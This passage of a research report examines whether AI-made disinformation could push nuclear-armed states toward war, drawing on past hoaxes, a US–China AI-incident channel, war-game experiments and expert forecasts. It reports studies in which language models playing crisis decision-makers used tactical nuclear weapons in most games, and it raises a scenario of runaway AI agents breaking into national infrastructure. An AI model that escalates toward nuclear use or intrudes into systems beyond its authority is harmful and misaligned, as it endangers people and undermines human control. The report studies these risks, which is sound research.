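The cases differ in who spread the false content and whether it changed the orders given to armed forces.

| Case | Who spread the falsehood | AI-made content | Effect on military orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax call, 2008 | A jailed militant, reportedly | No | Pakistan put its air force on alert |
| Invented Israeli threat, 2016 | A website | No | None known |
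| Hawaii alert, 2018 | A state agency, by mistake | No | None known |
| Dirty bomb claims, 2022 | The Russian government | Disputed | Russia said it was preparing for radioactive conditions |
| Przewodów, 2022 | An official and a news agency, by mistake | No | Poland raised readiness after a real explosion |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | The public, broadcasters and officials | Some | None traced to a fake |
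| US–Iran war, 2026 | Iran's military, the public and Trump | Some | None traced to a fake |

The hoax with the clearest military effect was a telephone call to one man. Videos seen by millions of people had no known effect on military orders. This fits the view that leaders rely more on their own officials and intelligence than on social media. If so, impersonating a foreign minister or forging an intelligence report would be more likely to change an order than posting a fake video for the public.

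Mistakes inside a government may be more dangerous for the same reason. In the ship incident that Biddle describes, an AI-generated assessment led American forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese vessel, although nobody had tried to deceive the analyst. The incident went further toward military action than any viral deepfake in these cases.

### Phone lines and the AI-incident channel

A call to someone with direct knowledge ended several of these scares. Rice asked Mukherjee whether he had threatened war, and Trump asked a general about the ship. In Hawaii and Poland, sensor data settled the question. Public corrections were slower and mattered less to the people giving orders.

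Direct lines have weaknesses too. Shoigu used his to deliver the dirty bomb story, which made it more alarming. Duda's conversation with someone impersonating Macron shows that a caller can sometimes get past a president's staff, so direct lines need a way to verify who is speaking. They also fail if the other side won't answer, as when China's defence minister refused to take Austin's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

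The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a separate channel for incidents involving AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called these "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text called them "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

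The channel could help with a kind of false alarm that existing military lines may handle badly. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche gives the example of runaway AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. Even an honest denial might not help if the government did not yet know what its own country's software had done.

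Progress had been slow by late November. Shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a direct channel as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Straits Times reported that it was an open question what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

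After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Such a rule would not have prevented the 2008 hoax, in which people made every decision. The AI-incident channel might help in a similar case, but only if the two governments count a forged voice or video as an incident.

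## War games and decision experiments

Nobody can rerun the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan without the fake videos to see whether the two governments would have acted differently. War games allow that kind of comparison. Players take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Organisers can run the same crisis many times and change one fact for randomly chosen teams. If those teams consistently act differently from the others, the changed fact is probably the cause. Survey experiments apply the same method to individuals, who read a short scenario and answer questions. They are cheaper and can include thousands of people, but each respondent spends a few minutes alone on a choice that a cabinet would debate for hours.

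Most war games are not experiments. Organisers usually write a new scenario, play it once or twice and discuss the lessons, which leaves them with nothing to compare.

### Hacking the command system

The closest large experiment is about doubts over nuclear command and control, not fake news. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran one game with 580 players in 115 teams, in several countries and online. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

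Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region, claims the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan. The two scenarios took about three hours, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves.

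The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams learned that they could hack the neighbour's command system, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour could do the same to them.

| What the team learned | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
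| It could hack the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour could hack it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

Many scholars had predicted that a government afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons would use them early. In the game, only teams that could hack the enemy used nuclear weapons. About nine teams did so, or 9 per cent of those that played the second scenario. If half of the teams could hack and this ability made no difference, the chance of all nine coming from that half would be about 1 in 500 (0.5⁹). The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is about three teams, so it could easily be due to chance.

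Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. Players trusted their own hack even though it was described as vaguely as the enemy's. Just over 30 per cent of the teams not offered a hack still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included hacking.

If this holds for disinformation, a false report that makes leaders feel safe could do more harm than one that frightens them. For example, a forged assessment that a rival's missiles do not work might encourage an attack.

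The vulnerable teams' restraint offers limited reassurance, because some players doubted that their weapons would work at all, whereas a government that expects to lose its missiles within the hour can still fire them. Every team in the second scenario read that the neighbour was considering a nuclear first strike, and no team without a hack struck first, but a forged warning could be much more specific.

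Some vulnerable teams took a different risk by automating retaliation or giving junior commanders launch authority. One team authorised its commanders to respond to a successful attack on the command system with nuclear weapons, even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons. Under that order, a false report of a hack could start a nuclear war even if it did not deceive the head of government. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that highly centralised networks are efficient but can create incentives to escalate deliberately.

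### Deepfakes in military exercises

Very few experiments have exposed decision-makers to false content during a simulated crisis, and no published one seems to have involved a nuclear crisis. The closest is a NATO exercise from late 2025, which Rauschenbach describes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. Experienced military planners received accurate reports that there was no imminent threat, along with a deepfake news video. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action because of the video.

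Rauschenbach works for Reality Defender, which made the deepfakes and sells detection software. Her account does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group that read the same reports without seeing the video. People in an exercise expect something to happen, so the planners may have taken a dramatic video as their cue to act. It is also unclear whether they could phone someone to check it, as Trump did when he saw the burning aircraft carrier. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies on the company's account, so it does not independently confirm the result.

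Kutielieva (2026), in *NATO narrowly repels attack in Russian-style cyber warfare simulation*, reports that a NATO team narrowly beat a Ukrainian team in a later NATO exercise, a three-day simulation of a disinformation campaign by a fictional state. The exercise tested skill in countering falsehoods, so the result provides little evidence about whether falsehoods would lead a government to attack.

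The players in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, an experimental game examining how AI might affect crises between nuclear powers, had worked in national security for at least ten years. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to pay for more games of this kind, to learn how AI influences real people making hard decisions.

### Public support for retaliation

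Experiments with the public have mostly used inflammatory messages rather than false ones. In a 2022 experiment, 1,687 Pakistani social media users read about an invented Indian missile attack that killed five soldiers and five civilians. They then read a message from a prime minister of the party they supported. The message was either escalatory or calming, and appeared as either a tweet or a press release.

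Respondents rated their support for retaliatory strikes on a scale from −1 to +1. Compared with the calming version, the escalatory version raised support by 0.08 among people who read a press release and by 0.22 among people who read a tweet. Those who read the escalatory tweet were also somewhat worse at remembering how many people had died. The tweets used more emotional language than the press releases, so the wording may have mattered more than the medium.

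This result fits Johnson's account of leaders trapped by their own public threats. A forged post might also raise support for retaliation if people thought it was real, but the experiment did not test this.

True news about other disputes can also shift opinion. Charaniya (2025) argues that violence in one territorial dispute makes people more hawkish about others, while a peaceful settlement makes them less so. In a face-to-face experiment with 2,513 people in India, learning that India had peacefully settled an earlier dispute modestly increased support for settling with its other neighbours, though the effect varied between people.

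False beliefs about nuclear weapons can be widespread before a crisis begins. Mir and Siddiqui (2022), in *Losing Facts to Fiction*, surveyed 2,373 Pakistani mobile phone users, most of them men. Nearly 62 per cent thought that Pakistan could destroy the United States with nuclear weapons within minutes. Pakistan has too few weapons to do this and cannot deliver them that far. People who believe the claim might underestimate the danger of a confrontation, but Mir and Siddiqui note that there is little research on how such beliefs affect behaviour.

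They also found that simply correcting misinformation did not undo the hostile attitudes associated with it. In experiments on rumours and vigilante violence in India and Pakistan, however, corrections reduced support for violence even among people who distrusted the group the rumour was about.

### Language models as players

In many recent simulations, AI models make the decisions instead of people. The best known is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study from February 2026. On each turn, a language model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but full-scale nuclear war was rare.

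The study is relevant to leaders who might take advice from AI, because a model that escalates this readily could make nuclear use seem like a normal option. It provides little evidence about whether false public content would mislead human leaders, since no humans made the decisions. Models also can't simply be substituted for people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds, and found that the models and the people behaved differently in the same US–China crisis.

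According to AI Frontiers, leaders are unlikely to follow a machine's nuclear advice against their own judgement. But AI could influence them through their staff, as in the ship incident Biddle describes.

Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, objects that the King's scenarios are abstract and reveal little about how real crises escalate. He gave a model material on military doctrine, past crises and war games, then ran more concrete scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to come when one side was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was at stake, and it usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he had already given the model lessons from war games.

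League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game with AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why the models escalate. The cause could be the models' training, their instructions or the rules of the game. War on the Rocks calls Payne's work thoughtful but criticises sweeping readings of it, including the claim that it proves AI in military systems will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation.

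### How far players resemble leaders

Players in a war game may take risks out of curiosity because nobody dies if it goes badly, or they may act more responsibly than they would in office because colleagues are watching. Even so, the strategist Thomas Schelling recalled that participants came to treat the crisis as one that could be real.

War games in which groups make the decisions may understate the risk of nuclear use. One player in the hacking game reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" them as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A US president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, so the game is a better model of the collective procedures in India and Pakistan than of the US procedure.

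Three hours is also an odd length for a crisis, too long for a missile warning and too short for most decisions about retaliation. Players cannot take a night to think or wait for a forensic report, which probably makes a fake more effective. On the other hand, they are not exhausted from several nights without sleep.

Experienced players know more than students about how governments work, but few have held a leader's power. People who become leaders may be unusually confident or willing to take risks.

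The scenario can push players towards a particular choice. If organisers hand a team a secret weapon, the players may assume they are supposed to use it. This cannot fully explain the popularity of hacking, because some teams added it without being offered the option. But Schneider and colleagues deliberately described an unrealistically powerful hack, and real leaders might trust a real one less.

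For these reasons, the share of teams that used nuclear weapons (9 per cent) is not an estimate of how often governments would. The difference between groups is more informative, because all the teams had the same low stakes, short deadline and invented crisis.

### A direct test of the crisis information route

A direct test could use the invented border crisis. Teams of current or former officials would receive intelligence reports, news and a social media feed. Half the teams, chosen at random, would also see the deepfake of the enemy general. Half, chosen in a separate random draw, would face an angry public and the nationalists' threat to bring down the government.

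The organisers would not reveal in advance which material was false. Teams could ask analysts about the video or phone the other side, but checking would take some of their limited time. The main outcome measured would be whether a team ordered an air strike. Before deciding, each player would privately estimate how likely the video was to be real and how much political damage restraint would cause.

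If the video led to more strikes, these private estimates would help show whether it had deceived the teams or only made them fear the public's reaction.

The test would have to be large. The number of teams needed in each half is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of teams that order a strike without and with the video. The first two numbers correspond to the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a rise from 20 to 35 per cent, the organisers would need about 135 teams in each half. At five players per team, that is 1,350 people, more than twice as many as in the hacking game. A game with 115 teams in total could reliably detect only a much larger rise, from 20 to about 44 per cent.

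Testing whether the video and public pressure are more dangerous together would require about four times as many teams to detect an effect of the same size. Another version of the experiment could show some teams a genuine video to measure how often they dismiss real evidence.

This test would measure whether false content leads to a first military strike, but not whether it leads to nuclear use, which would probably be too rare even in a test this large. Governments could most easily recruit serving officials for it, but they would have good reason to keep the result secret if those officials believed the false content.

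## Expert surveys and forecasts

Several panels have estimated the chance of nuclear war, and others have rated the dangers of disinformation, AI and unemployment. Respondents to the surveys described here were not asked how much AI's effects on jobs or public information would change the chance of nuclear war.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Between March and May 2024, the survey asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters" (people who have outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in prediction contests) to estimate the chance that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

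The median specialist gave 5 per cent, and the middle half gave between 1 and 18.5 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 1 per cent, and the middle half gave between 0.15 and 2.3 per cent. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10 per cent. The specialists' median is about 0.25 per cent a year if spread evenly over the period.

Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys, some of which appear below.

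| Year | Outcome | Specialists' median | Comparison group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% (11 people) | 30% (23 non-specialists) |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% (79 people) | Not asked |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% (12 people) | 1.8% (88 superforecasters) |
| 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% (110 people) | 1% (41 superforecasters) |

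These figures do not form a trend, because the outcomes range from a single attack to the death of a tenth of humanity.

Forecasts over shorter periods vary even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, according to *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another group put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent and thought escalation would most likely start with an accident or a false alarm.

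Some newer surveys ask people whether they expect nuclear use rather than how likely it is. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025*, nearly half of more than 350 strategists and other specialists expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This share of respondents is not a probability, because if they had all put the chance at 45 per cent, none of them would have said they expected it.

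### Events that would change the forecasts

Williams and colleagues also asked how participants would revise their 2045 forecasts if particular events happened by 2030. The table gives the median chance of each event and the median change in the forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, specialists | Change in risk, specialists | Chance, superforecasters | Change in risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
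| Inadvertent nuclear detonation | 1.3% | × 3 | 0.1% | × 3 |
| Russia and the US fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
| India and Pakistan fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 20% | × 1.4 | 6.5% | No change |

An inadvertent detonation here means that a state launches nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The question about this came closest to the crisis information route. On the specialists' medians, such a launch would account for about 0.2 percentage points of the 5 per cent risk (1.3 per cent × 15 per cent). The calculation is rough, because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other and the launch would have to happen by 2030. The definition also fits the route poorly, because it includes launches caused by faulty radar but excludes a case where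 a forged video provokes an air strike and a leader then deliberately uses a nuclear weapon.

One question on domestic politics asked about changes in a country's score on an index of liberal democracy, but Williams and colleagues left out the results because a typographical error led participants to answer different versions. Even without the error, the answers would have revealed little about political decay in most nuclear-armed states, because the question asked about a fall in the score only for the United States and about a rise for China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

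Participants who gave higher forecasts raised disinformation themselves as a possible cause of escalation, but the survey's questions about AI concerned control of the weapons. One asked about a policy under which five nuclear powers would assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the riskiest uses. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) has a similar focus, describing a project in which professional forecasters judge whether measures to build confidence between nuclear-armed states would succeed.

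### The World Economic Forum's risk survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers both disinformation and unemployment. More than 1,300 people from business, universities, government and other organisations answered its main survey between 12 August and 22 September 2025. They chose the risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, then rated the severity of 33 risks over two and ten years on a scale from 1 to 7.

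| Risk | Chose it for 2026 | Rank, two years | Rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based armed conflict | 14% | 5 | 12 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30 | 5 |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 2% | 13 | 14 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28 | 20 |

Respondents rated how bad each risk would be, not how likely it was. Disinformation could therefore outrank weapons of mass destruction because people see its effects every day. The categories also overlap. The World Economic Forum suggests AI may rank so low in the two-year outlook partly because respondents count its effects under disinformation or armed conflict. Nuclear weapons share a category with biological and chemical hazards, so the survey has no separate rating for nuclear war.

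Respondents also considered which risks could lead to others. They made inequality the most interconnected risk for the second year running, followed by an economic downturn. The report's map of these connections grades influence from low to high. Links from unemployment to polarisation, and from polarisation to armed conflict, would form part of a route from job loss to nuclear war. But the map doesn't show whether a strong connection means that one risk often makes another slightly worse or occasionally makes it much worse, a difference that is crucial for nuclear war.

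In a separate survey, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. In Pakistan, lack of economic opportunity or unemployment came first and disinformation third, though the answers do not show that AI caused the unemployment. In India, cyber insecurity came first, inequality second and armed conflict fifth.

### Surveys of AI researchers

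AI researchers are more worried about false information than about most other social effects of their work. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Eighty-six per cent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 71 per cent thought the same about AI making economic inequality worse.

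The same survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Both questions were about what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs.

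*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language software, mentioned nuclear war only as a measure of scale. Thirty-six per cent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 73 per cent agreed that automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Neither question was about whether such social change might cause a nuclear war. AI researchers would have no special expertise on that, and the survey predates much of the recent progress in AI.

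### The Doomsday Clock

On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Clock after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates.

The Doomsday Clock covers climate change and biological threats as well as nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists a growing arms race, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and three conflicts involving nuclear powers. It warns that AI could end up "supercharging mis- and disinformation campaigns" and undermine the factual public debate needed to deal with nuclear war and other threats. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) adds that deepfakes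 have improved dramatically while many platforms are moderating less content.

In this argument, false information makes it harder for societies to reduce an existing danger. This is closer to the political paralysis that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe than to a fake provoking an attack. The board also calls autocracy a "threat accelerant", but does not attribute its rise to AI. The statement does not mention job loss.

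The Doomsday Clock's setting is a panel's judgement. A setting of 85 seconds to midnight can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, and a move of four seconds doesn't correspond to any particular increase in risk. The Clock gives no date by which a catastrophe is expected, so nobody can check later whether a setting was accurate. It also doesn't show how much of the latest move was due to AI.

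### Why these judgements are hard to check

Numerical forecasts of nuclear war are easier to interpret than the Doomsday Clock but almost as hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2045 and another gives 1 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, the result favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 4 per cent. Williams and colleagues note that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Superforecasters' records are a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but neither superforecasters nor specialists have a record of predicting nuclear wars.

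The gap between the two groups also affects any estimate of AI's contribution, because the same proportional increase in risk would add five times as many percentage points to the specialists' median as to the superforecasters'. The specialists' median may be higher because people who worry about nuclear war are more likely to specialise in it, or because specialists know about dangers that a good general forecaster would miss.

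Agreement among experts can also be misleading if they share the same assumptions. Most specialists in the 2024 survey worked at universities or think tanks, and few came from eastern Europe or East Asia. Herb Lin used to sit on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, so his warnings about AI and the board's are not fully independent.

Adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each one can only make it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 professional forecasters and planners. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and its average estimate was more than three times as high. A survey that described layoffs, riots and a border clash before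 asking about nuclear war could inflate the answers in the same way.

Careful respondents also make logical errors. In the 2024 survey, 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one forecast that contradicted their other answers or their written reasoning. One error was saying that the risk would rise both if an event happened and if it didn't.

### Questions that would isolate each route

A better survey would have participants estimate the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon in an attack by the end of 2036, before it mentioned AI. They would then compare pairs of possible futures that differ in only one respect.

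| Route | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI advances quickly, and unemployment in a nuclear-armed state stays 5 points higher for two years | AI advances just as quickly, but employment holds steady |
| Slow information | AI-made political content keeps growing for ten years | It stays at its 2026 level, and AI's other effects are unchanged |
| Crisis information | Soldiers die in a border clash between nuclear-armed states, and a convincing forged order spreads for two days | The same clash happens without the forgery |

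The question about job loss has to hold AI progress constant because mass unemployment would be a sign of very capable AI, which could also make military competition more dangerous. For example, a forecaster might raise the chance of nuclear use from 5 to 8 per cent on learning that AI has caused mass unemployment. If the same forecaster would give 7 per cent for equally capable AI without the unemployment, only one of the three extra percentage points comes from job loss. Williams and colleagues had participants make a similar distinction for policies, counting only what a policy would cause and ignoring what its adoption would reveal about the world. They did not have participants do this for the events in their first survey.

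Forecasters should also compare the risk if an event happens with the risk if it doesn't, rather than with their original forecast. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that forged recordings will appear in the next crisis, and the chance of nuclear use is 6 per cent if they do and 3 per cent if they don't. The overall forecast is then 5.7 per cent. Learning that forgeries will appear raises it only to 6 per cent, even though they double the risk. This may partly explain why the median participant in 2024 would not have changed their forecast after a terrorist attack in India blamed on Pakistan, since many may already have expected one.

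The answers would then give the risk added by each route:

added risk = chance of the event × (chance of nuclear use with it − chance without it)

If unemployment had a 20 per cent chance of rising by 5 points, and that rise increased the risk of nuclear use from 5 to 6 per cent, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall risk. Researchers could also ask forecasters about another pair of futures that combines job loss with forgeries, to find out whether they expect the two to be more dangerous together.

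The survey should also ask about each step separately, including whether job losses would bring down a government and whether its successor would start a conflict. Labour economists could answer the first questions, political scientists the middle ones and nuclear specialists the last, while superforecasters could answer all of them. The outcomes of some early steps would be known within a few years, so researchers could then give more weight to people who had predicted them well. But a good record on unemployment would be weak evidence that someone could predict what a leader would do with nuclear weapons.
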